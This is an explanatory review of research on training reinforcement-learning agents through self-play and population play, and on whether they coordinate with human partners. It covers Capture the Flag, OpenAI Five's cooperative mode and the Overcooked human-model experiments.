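# Getting agents trained in competitive populations to work cooperatively with humans

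## Games, training partners and the problem of meeting a stranger

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. To learn a multiplayer game, the agent needs others to play with, and people cannot play for long enough. Some of the card-playing agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) practised for 20 billion turns. Researchers therefore train agents with copies of themselves or with other learning agents. In purely competitive two-player games, such as Go and poker, this has produced programs stronger than any human. It is much less clear whether agents trained this way can work together with people, whom they have never met in training, or how the training should change if they cannot.

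### Policies, rewards and four kinds of game

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent has observed, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number, from the environment, meaning the game or simulated world. The return is the total reward from one episode, or one game from start to finish. Since chance affects the return, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many episodes. Many papers also shrink later rewards a little. In the formula in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), a reward that arrives i steps ahead is multiplied by γ^i, where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1.

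In a game with more than one player, each player's return depends on everyone's policy, and games differ in how the players' returns are related. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs and succeed or fail together. A team game, such as five-a-side football, has shared reward within each team and competition between teams. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want a deal but disagree about the price.

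Usage varies, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses "team game" for the common-payoff case. It also notes that a common payoff requires identical preferences over outcomes, which two people do not have if each wants the same prize for themselves. Humans rarely meet this condition exactly; even footballers on the same team care who scores. A programmer can meet it by giving two agents the same reward.

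Pure conflict is rare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that adding a third player to a contest usually gives two of the players a reason to cooperate. Research does not reflect this rarity. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. So the standard ways of supplying an agent with training partners have succeeded mostly in games where the partner is an opponent.

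### Where the training partners come from

The simplest case is a partner whose policy never changes. A best response is then any policy that earns the highest expected return against that partner. The partner can be treated as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent learning can search for a best response. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that this reduction to a single-agent problem is exact while the other players keep their policies fixed but breaks down once they also learn, because the problem then changes while the agent is solving it.

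In self-play the learning agent or its copies control every player. Training starts from a more or less random policy. The copies play a batch of games, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, the updated policy goes back into every seat, and the cycle repeats. The partner is always exactly as good as the learner and always has the same habits. (Some versions also bring back older copies.)

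In population play, several different agents learn by playing with and against one another. For each episode, the trainer draws some of them at random, lets them play and updates them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a population of 32 in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They argue that when the agents share a payoff, this training encourages them all to play the same way, so much of the population's variety disappears and the result is not so different from self-play.

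Despite its name, population-based training was introduced as a way to tune the settings of a learning algorithm, such as how large a step it takes at each update. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to machine translation as well as games. Many networks train in parallel with different settings, and every so often each compares its performance with the others'. A weak network copies the weights and settings of a stronger one, changes the settings at random, and continues training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a version for games with several agents, in which pairs from the population train together and altered copies of the best agents replace the worst at the end of each round. Some papers use the name more loosely. *Learning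 Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) applies it to any training in which a mixture of policies play one another, with or without the replacement step.

Strouse and colleagues combine these pieces. They first train a pool of simulated partners, called the partner population, then freeze it and train a single agent as the best response to the whole pool. An agent trained to work with many different partners is called a cooperator. Because the frozen partners cannot adjust to the cooperator, it has to adjust to them.

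### Two people on a path

Two people walk towards each other on a narrow path. Each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1; otherwise they bump into each other and each scores 0.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **One keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **One keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

"Keep left" and "keep right" are conventions: equally good ways to coordinate, each of which works only if the partner uses it too.

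Suppose an agent learns this game in self-play, and let p be the probability that its policy keeps left. Both walkers use the same policy, so the expected return is p² + (1 − p)², which has its minimum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. The slope is 4p − 2, which is positive above the midpoint and negative below it. Once chance in the first few games moves p away from 0.5, learning pushes it further in the same direction until the agent always keeps left or always keeps right. Either policy earns the maximum self-play return of 1. The game favours neither side, so about half of all training runs end up on the left and half on the right.

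The cross-play score is the return when separately trained agents play together. If we pair one walker from each of two separate runs, they follow the same convention with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so cross-play averages 0.5. No single pair scores 0.5, because half the pairs always pass successfully and the other half always collide. With n equally good conventions, the second run matches the first with probability 1/n, so cross-play averages 1/n, or 0.1 when n is 10. Self-play stays at 1 for any n, so a perfect self-play score doesn't show how well the agent will do with a stranger.

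Cross-play can mislead as well. If a quirk of the training method makes agents keep left in 80 percent of runs, the average cross-play score rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, though no agent has learned anything about strangers. The same agents would average 0.2 with people who all keep right.

More training would not help, since the agents from both runs already play the game perfectly. Each run has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Garrido-Merchán attributes the problem to a familiar shortcut, which treats a common-payoff game as a problem for one decision-maker who picks everybody's actions. The shortcut gives the correct best achievable score but loses the information about which of several best combinations each separate player will aim for.

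In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit, so at equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds, and each has an expected score of 0. If the players come from different training runs that both reached equilibrium, the expected score is still 0. Mixing players from such runs leaves the expected score unchanged in every two-player zero-sum game, including games with many equilibria. The first player's equilibrium policy guarantees it an expected score of at least some value v whatever the opponent does, and the second player's equilibrium policy limits the first to at most v, so any such pair produces an expected score of exactly v.

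The guarantee also covers human opponents. Someone who shows heads 80 percent of the time still cannot beat the equilibrium player on average. The equilibrium player does not exploit this habit, although the best response, always calling heads, would win 0.6 points a round. The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which is not assured. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe a popular learning rule that cycles endlessly in some zero-sum games. In a team game, the guarantee applies between the two sides, which are opposed as in chess, but not between teammates, who need to coordinate as in the path example.

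Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a version of the path story in which robots swerve left or right and crash half the time in cross-play. Language models can also fail to coordinate when they have learned different conventions. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull right) and another on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models learned from written examples rather than play, so the experiment is evidence about what happens once two conventions exist, but not about how self-play produces them.

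### Coordinating without practice

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name, zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training, without any practice together. In the paper's narrower formal version, several designers agree only on a learning method, each trains agents separately, and the agents then play together. Researchers usually measure success by inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one method that differ in their random starting numbers. Hu and colleagues defend this as a first filter that takes little effort, because if runs of the same method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents from a different method, let alone with people.

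When separately trained agents from the same method are paired, failure is stronger evidence that they will coordinate badly with strangers than success is that they will coordinate well. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) therefore also reports cross-play between different training methods. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) criticises the field for moving towards agents that coordinate only with others trained by the same algorithm.

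Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem than zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes it with three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they play, and everybody shares a common objective, though some teammates may also have their own aims. The survey's example is a drop-in soccer match among strangers, where a forward might get a bonus for goals and a midfielder one for assists. It treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical.

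Hu and colleagues distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in two ways. First, an ad hoc teammate typically learns about the others as it plays, whereas a zero-shot agent arrives with a fixed policy. That policy can still react to a partner through a rule such as "if the other person drifts right, go right", which helps whenever there is time to watch. Second, ad hoc teammates may be anybody, while the zero-shot setting assumes that the partner was also built to meet strangers. People were not built to coordinate with a particular piece of software, and they bring habits from elsewhere, so experiments with human partners are closer to ad hoc teamwork even when they are described as zero-shot coordination. Strouse and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the study of ad hoc teamwork to language models, which must work together in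 ordinary language with no protocol agreed in advance.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from two common-payoff games. One is Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, which Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two cooks move around a small grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The difficulty depends on the kitchen's layout. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for some of the jobs, and in Coordination Ring they have to travel round a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination neither cook can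 serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit it is better to pass onions across the counter than to carry them round it. Carroll and colleagues add up points over 400 steps, while Strouse and colleagues, whose cooks make tomato soup, count deliveries over 540, so the raw scores are not directly comparable.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The group tries to build one stack per colour from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. Giving a hint means pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand, and it uses one of eight information tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack recovers a token. Playing a wrong card loses the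 group one of its three lives. Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs, so good players also infer meaning from the choice of hint. For example, if a teammate points out a single red card, it is probably playable. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of 0 under the published rules, though Hu and colleagues let players keep their points in tests with people.

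Such unspoken meanings are conventions, and Hanabi allows a great many of them. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by self-play on the shared score, using one leading method and varying only the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

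### Winning beside, coordinating with and serving a person

"Works well with people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. One meaning is that an agent and a person win when they play on the same side. This can happen without much cooperation, as when a football team wins because of a brilliant striker who never passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage of mixed human-AI teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag may have come from the agents' individual ability.

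To coordinate with a person, an agent has to fit its actions to theirs so that the pair achieves what neither could by ignoring the other. The shared return measures this fairly well in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where a cook who ignores the partner can't serve anything. It measures coordination less well in roomier kitchens, where a fast agent can score well mostly alone.

Serving a person means advancing that person's own goals. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "horizontal" cooperation, between parties whose preferences all count, from the "vertical" relation, in which a human's preferences take priority over the machine's. They note that if the machine's preferences match the human's, the two have a pure common interest. In theory, service is then a common-payoff game, but the agent is not given the payoff. In Overcooked, the programmer sets the same reward for every player, but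 a player who wants to practise plating soup may get an excellent score and no practice if their partner plates every dish first.

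## Teams trained to win, tested with human teammates (2018 to 2019)

The first direct evidence on whether agents trained in competitive populations can play alongside people came from two team games. DeepMind tested its agents with human teammates in 2018, using the Capture the Flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. OpenAI did the same in 2019 with Dota 2, a fantasy battle game for teams of five. Both groups trained their agents to beat other agents, without any human players. But the agents had teammates in training, so they practised a kind of cooperation from the start. Neither project tested how an agent trained only against opponents would play with a human partner.

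### How the Capture the Flag agents learned

In Capture the Flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by picking up the other team's flag and carrying it to their own flag, which must be at its base. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play the game in teams of two. Each agent received the pixels of its own first-person view and its game points, chose an action 15 times a second, and could not send messages to its teammate. A program generated a new indoor map for each game (procedural generation), so memorising a route did not help.

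Thirty agents learned at the same time through population play. For each game, the training system picked one agent at random, drew three others with a preference for similar skill, and randomly split the four into teams. It was about 18 times more likely to draw an evenly matched agent than one the first agent would beat 90 percent of the time. Agents learn more from close games because a predictable result carries little information. Changing the teams also addressed a weakness of shared rewards. *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019) reports that when DeepMind trained agents in fixed pairs, one agent could end up sitting in a corner while the other did the work.

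A game lasts 4,500 steps, and an agent whose only reward comes at the end has to find out which of its actions mattered. When Jaderberg and colleagues tried this with self-play, the agents learned nothing. They therefore optimised at two levels. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or a teammate's capture. Each agent had its own table of weights, w, which turned these events into rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's policy to maximise the expected total:

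inner objective = E[ Σ γ^t × w(ρ_t) ]

Here ρ_t stands for the points event at step t, Σ adds up all the steps of the game, and E is the average over maps, teammates and opponents. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward seven seconds away counts for about a third of its full value, and a result several minutes away counts for practically nothing. That is why the agents needed rewards along the way. The second level then selected the weights by whether they led to victories:

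outer objective = P(the agent's team wins)

This level used population-based training, in which weaker agents copied and altered the settings of stronger ones, including their reward weights. The system decided which of two agents was weaker by estimating from past games how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

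After about 450,000 games each, the agents, called For The Win (FTW), played well above the level of strong human players. Agents trained by self-play on Quake's ordinary points never reached that level. Neither of the two objectives rewards an agent for being easy to play with. Good teamwork raises the chance of winning, but the agents trained only with partners from their own population of 30.

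### The tournament with human players

Jaderberg and colleagues then recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and ran five tournaments of eight players each. After two warm-up games against scripted bots, every participant played seven games. Their teammate and opponents were randomly selected from people, FTW agents and a simpler version of those agents. The organisers did not tell participants which players were human or allow them to communicate.

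Two FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two people. No pair of people beat a pair of FTW agents, but a person with an agent as teammate did, with a win probability of 5 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met. Lu reports that mixed pairs also outperformed pairs of people, and that participants preferred having an AI teammate. In a survey reported in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

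Of these results, only the survey bears directly on cooperation. Since participants did not know which teammates were agents, their general opinion of AI probably had little effect on the ratings. But people are likely to think well of a teammate who keeps scoring, so a high rating is not clear evidence of good cooperation.

The human teammates were also a weak standard of comparison, because they were strangers who could not talk. In a separate study by Jaderberg and colleagues, two professional games testers who could talk freely played as a pair against a fixed pair of FTW agents. After six hours of practice on a single complicated map, the testers won consistently. They had drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes, and they timed their captures to avoid the agents. When the map changed with every game, as it had in the agents' training, this approach no longer worked well, and the testers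 won 25 percent of games and drew about 6 percent. People who practise together and talk can therefore do much better than the pairs in the tournament, although the testers were also professionals and probably stronger players to begin with.

### OpenAI Five's cooperative mode

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, which used self-play instead of a population. The latest policy played against itself in 80 percent of the training games and against older versions in the rest. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, and the copies received nearly the same information about the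 game.

The reward made the contest between the teams zero-sum, since the system subtracted whatever the opposing team earned. Inside a team, a setting called team spirit determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. τ rose from 0.3 to 1 over the training run, so by the end the heroes on a team were playing a common-payoff game. OpenAI stated in 2019 that its training process "focuses exclusively on beating other bots". This is true of the goal, but throughout some 45,000 years of simulated play the policy had also controlled heroes with four teammates, all of them copies of itself.

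In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. At the same event OpenAI presented a cooperative mode in which people controlled some of the heroes on the agents' team. The company had considered such a match the year before but had assumed it would need dedicated training, which turned out to be unnecessary because the same policy could be used. Testers reported that they felt supported by the agents, learned from playing beside them and enjoyed it. OpenAI called the agents' ability to play with humans "rudimentary", but cited "the ease with which we turned a competitive AI into a cooperative one" as a reason to hope that future AI systems could be very beneficial to people if developers actively worked towards this.

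Jorien van der Heijden, a Dota commentator known as Sheever, reported that one of the agents on her team gave its hero's life to help her. She joked that it must have assumed she knew what she was doing, when obviously she didn't. She may have been close to right. In self-play, a teammate's decisions are as good as the agent's own, so supporting them usually helps the team. An agent with that habit would make sacrifices for a human teammate, but it would also support the human's mistakes. A single anecdote cannot show whether this is what happened, but it is as consistent with poor coordination as with good coordination.

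The public match is no more conclusive. Micah Carroll and Rohin Shah, two of the researchers behind the later Overcooked study, discussed it in a Berkeley blog post quoted in *Machines Collaborating with Humans* (2019). Both teams had three agents and two human experts, so one team was bound to win however badly the agents and people worked together, and the result can't be used to judge their cooperation. Carroll and Shah also noted that some problems came up in the short discussion after the game. A reporter who tried the cooperative mode at the event, and whose article appears in Eloti Designs' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*, lost heavily despite having world-class agents on the team.

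Far more data came from the Arena, a four-day public trial later that month. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games, according to OpenAI's totals, which were reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). People also played 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times as many, but OpenAI gave no win rate for these. Berner and colleagues also report only the competitive results from the Arena. OpenAI's research question for the trial was whether people could find reliable ways to beat the agents.

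The competitive results cannot replace the missing cooperative ones. Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, but as Shah points out in *Human-AI Collaboration*, that guarantee does not hold with an unfamiliar teammate.

### Telling skill from cooperation

The rating system in the Capture the Flag study helps to show how hard it is to tell whether a mixed team won through cooperation or through the agent's skill alone. Jaderberg and colleagues used a version of the Elo ratings familiar from chess, in which a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is the first team's total minus the second team's, the formula is:

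chance that the first team wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This formula has no term for how well two teammates fit together, so it can model a world in which only individual skill counts. A mixed pair, in which a person replaces one of two agents, has a 5 percent chance of winning, or odds of 19 to 1 against. In the formula, each such replacement multiplies the odds against winning by 19, so replacing both agents with people makes the odds 361 to 1 against.

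| Match | First team's chance if only skill counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person and agent against two agents | 5% (used to set the skill gap) | 5% |
| Two people against two agents | 0.3% | The people never won |
| Person and agent against two people | 95% | Mixed pairs did better |

The 40 participants played seven games each, so there were at most 280 games. Even if every game had matched two people against two FTW agents, the people would have been expected to win less than one. Jaderberg and colleagues read the finding that a person beat two agents only with an agent's help as a sign of cooperation, but the model predicts the same finding without any cooperation. The calculation is rough, because it treats all participants as equally skilled and the 5 percent rests on few games. It also doesn't show that the agents failed to cooperate, only that these results would look much the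 same either way.

There is separate evidence that the agents were much stronger as individuals. They hit 80 percent of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48 percent for people, and on one measure they reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. Reflexes were only part of the advantage. In a further study, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay similar to a human player's reaction time. (Lu describes this delay as part of the original tournament.) Strong human players still won only 21 percent of their games against these agents, which made about as many tags as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Paired with a person, such an agent would often have done most of the scoring.

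DeepMind's researchers looked for teamwork in the agents' behaviour. "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle," Jaderberg told *The New York Times*, in an interview quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind’s Gamer AI is Better At Co-op Mode Than Human Players*. He pointed instead to agents that wait inside the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which makes sense only if a teammate is handling the other tasks. This is a real but undemanding division of labour, because it works with any teammate who brings flags home. Earlier in training, the agents had often followed their teammates around, but they mostly stopped as they learned to play different roles.

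Jaderberg and colleagues also found information about teammates in the agents' networks. One artificial neuron was active only while the agent's teammate held the flag. An agent needs such information to coordinate, but having it does not mean the agent adjusts to how a particular partner plays.

The same paper also tests pairs of agents fetching flags together with no opponents, on maps they had not seen before. Pairs of FTW agents scored 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the scripted bots and 44 for FTW agents trained on this task alone. Fighting skill gives no advantage here, so the result shows that agents trained to win against others can also do well at a task with nobody to beat. However, faster navigation also raises the score, so the test doesn't isolate cooperation, and each agent was paired with a copy of itself.

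To separate cooperation from skill, researchers would have to keep the person and the opponents the same and change only the teammate. The most informative comparison is between an agent and a human teammate who are equally good on their own. If the person's team does better with the agent, the agent's individual skill cannot be the reason. University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes an experiment of this type, using a game similar to Pong and an AI player whose skill was matched to that of the human players. Pairs of people outperformed human-AI pairs, and the people were better at understanding and adjusting to their partners. The game was much simpler than those DeepMind's and OpenAI's agents played, and the experiment did not use those agents, so it does not overturn the earlier results. It shows that a preference for AI teammates in a tournament where skill was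 not matched may disappear when skill is matched.

Another approach, from research on human groups, is to predict a group's score from what its members achieve alone, then compare the prediction with the group's actual score. *Supplement to "Team Players"* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) describes tasks designed for both individuals and groups, with only small changes between versions. When groups that include a certain person regularly do better than predicted, Weidmann and Deming call this the team player effect. For game-playing agents, one-on-one matches could supply the individual scores.

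It would also help to test the agent with a teammate who stands still. If the team scores at least as well with this idle teammate as with a person, the person is adding nothing to the score. A higher score with the person would mean that the person is contributing, though perhaps only by playing independently alongside the agent. Testing a version of the agent that receives no information about its teammate would show whether the agent's responses to the person matter.

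Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI reported comparisons of this kind. They also did not measure whether an agent and a person improved with practice together; in the Capture the Flag tournament, random draws kept changing the teams. Success in both projects meant winning, so it is unknown whether the agents helped people with anything else they wanted from the game. Researchers later studied this question with agents for the team game Honor of Kings.

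OpenAI's remark about "ease" therefore goes further than its evidence. The two projects support only the narrower conclusion that agents that have learned to win in teams of agents can still be useful, and pleasant to play with, when people take some of the places. In both games, a strong player can also contribute a lot without coordinating closely with teammates, which can hide a failure to coordinate. Carroll and colleagues chose Overcooked because it gives players less opportunity to do this, and they found that agents trained by self-play coordinated well with copies of themselves but not with people.

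## Why self-play partners failed with people in Overcooked (2019)

Agents that trained only with other agents have beaten human experts at Go, Quake, Dota and StarCraft. This is a little surprising, since learned policies often do badly in situations unlike those in training, such as playing against people for the first time. Carroll and colleagues suggested that competition explains the agents' success. A person who departs from strong play helps the agent in a purely competitive game, but can hurt them both when they are on the same side.

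The 2019 study used a version of Overcooked built to test this idea. All its agents trained on a shared reward and had no opponents, so the results are evidence about self-play in common-payoff games, not about agents trained to compete.

### Weak opponents and weak partners

The argument runs as follows:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play moves a policy towards an equilibrium, which guarantees a minimum expected score against any opponent.
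2. In a common-payoff game, self-play moves a policy towards whatever works best with its own copy, which guarantees nothing with anybody else.
3. People do not play like the copy.
4. The agent will therefore do worse with people than with its copy, and training it with a model of human play should recover some of the loss.

A small game shows how the first two steps differ. The agent goes left or right, then the human sees that move and chooses left or right. The numbers are the agent's score, taken from a pair of diagrams by Carroll and colleagues.

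| | Human replies left | Human replies right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the game is zero-sum, so the human wants the agent's score to be low. A perfect opponent always replies left, which gives the agent 1 if it goes left and 3 if it goes right. It should go right. If the opponent blunders and replies right, the agent gets 7 instead of 3. When the opponent blunders with probability q, the agent's expected score is 3 + 4q, which never falls below 3. (Against someone who blunders more than two thirds of the time, going left would be even better, but an agent that keeps going right still gets at least its 3.)

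Now suppose both players receive the number in the table. A perfect partner always replies right, so going left earns 8 and going right earns 7, and an agent trained in self-play learns to go left. If its human partner then replies left by mistake, both get 1, the worst score in the table. If the partner makes this mistake with probability q, going left earns 8 − 7q on average and going right earns 7 − 4q, so going right is better once the partner errs more than a third of the time.

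With a partner who errs half the time, going left earns 4.5 and going right earns 5. The agent goes left, so its score drops from 8 to 4.5. Three points of that loss are unavoidable, because no policy can earn more than 5 with this partner. The other half point comes from having trained for the wrong partner. The experiment had to separate these two losses, since otherwise a low score with people might show only that people make mistakes.

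Coordination can fail even when the partner is good at the game. The two walkers on the path collide if they have learned different conventions, although each coordinates perfectly with a copy of itself.

The first two steps of the argument rest on mathematics, with some qualifications. Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán notes that the average of the policies over training can converge while the final policy keeps cycling. The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games, but *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that self-play policies can still carry over to new players if the game is close enough to a set of two-player contests. More computing power does not restore the guarantee. In 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*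 gave the example of a cooperative game with free communication, where an agent trained without human data would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The third and fourth steps are claims about people, and they needed an experiment.

### A model of human play

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing in each of the five kitchens. They recruited the players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped very weak games, roughly those in which the pair scored less than one person could alone, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

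The researchers then randomly split the games from each kitchen into two halves and trained a model on each half by behaviour cloning. This kind of model learns to predict what a person did in each recorded situation, then plays by choosing actions with the predicted probabilities. One model served as a training partner, and the other was held back as a human proxy to stand in for people in tests. Both models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of the models played about as well as an average person. The models did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

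The main experiment compared three kinds of agent, each trained separately for every kitchen. One learned by self-play. Another learned by population-based training, in a population of only three agents where every pair practised together. The last learned with the cloned human model as its partner. In most kitchens, agents that started out with a competent human model never became good cooks, because they let the model earn the reward. Their training therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model, except in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone.

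Each agent then played with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues compared its return over 400 steps with its return when playing with agents like itself, and with the return of an agent that had trained with the proxy itself, which they called the gold standard. Like the 5 in the example above, the gold standard shows roughly how much a well-prepared agent can achieve with this imperfect partner.

The self-play and population-based agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned model's score with the same partner. The gold standard was lower than the self-play agents' return with their copies, so the proxy's mistakes explain some of the drop. But the self-play agents also fell far short of the gold standard, which those mistakes cannot explain. The agent trained with the human model did much better and came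 closer to the gold standard.

This test favours the human-model agent, because its training partner and the proxy came from the same method and the same group of players. The proxy also misses some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared cloned models with the original recordings in three of the kitchens and found that the models covered only part of the human range in the share of onions and deliveries each player handled.

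### Sixty people

For the test with people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants, aged 20 to 59, again through Mechanical Turk. Each participant played with only one kind of agent, in all five kitchens. The human-model agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

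The result agrees with that of the proxy test, but the advantage was smaller, and its statistical significance depends partly on which games are counted. After inspecting the data, Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games because many participants had made little effort to cook and had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With all the games included, the advantage over the population-based agent remains significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent is just short of significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). Discarding the games is defensible if the question is how agents do with people who are trying to cook, but it leaves little evidence about less willing partners. The two tests also used slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

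Carroll and colleagues offer two guesses about why the advantage shrank. The first is that people learn during a game how to get good results from an awkward partner, which the proxy cannot do, and this helps the self-play agents most because they are the most awkward. The second is that the cloned model imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which made training with it less useful.

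The main finding held up in a larger study. Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game and tested their agents with 114 people, and the agent trained with a human model again scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. The result for populations held up less well. Agents from population play with 32 members did better than self-play agents, and with human partners they delivered about as many dishes as the human-model agent did, though participants preferred the human-model agent. Strouse and colleagues suspect that the earlier population of three was too small to stay varied. Carroll and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against self-play than against training in populations.

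### What went wrong in the kitchens

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, but people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents usually moved round the loop in one fixed direction for each part of the job. If the person came the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even with someone standing in it, and people learned to keep clear.

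The human-model agent used either pot, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, it took the shorter path when fetching soup, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go along with the person's choice of direction. Carroll and colleagues concluded that its advantage came from adapting to the partner, meaning that its fixed policy reacted to what the person was doing. The agent did not learn during the game. The cloned model it trained with didn't either, so the agent never encountered a partner in training who learned while playing, as people do.

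Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation, and they did not measure how often each failure occurred or how much it lowered the score. Strouse and colleagues measured how evenly each player used two pots, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People averaged 0.14, while self-play agents strongly favoured a single pot, which supports the explanation about the waiting cook. But their agent trained with a human model also strongly favoured one pot and still did better than the self-play agent, so flexibility about pots cannot be the whole reason that such training helps. One participant in their study wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

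The human-model agents also failed in some situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested all three kinds of agent from the 2019 study in Cramped Room and found that they could get stuck when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

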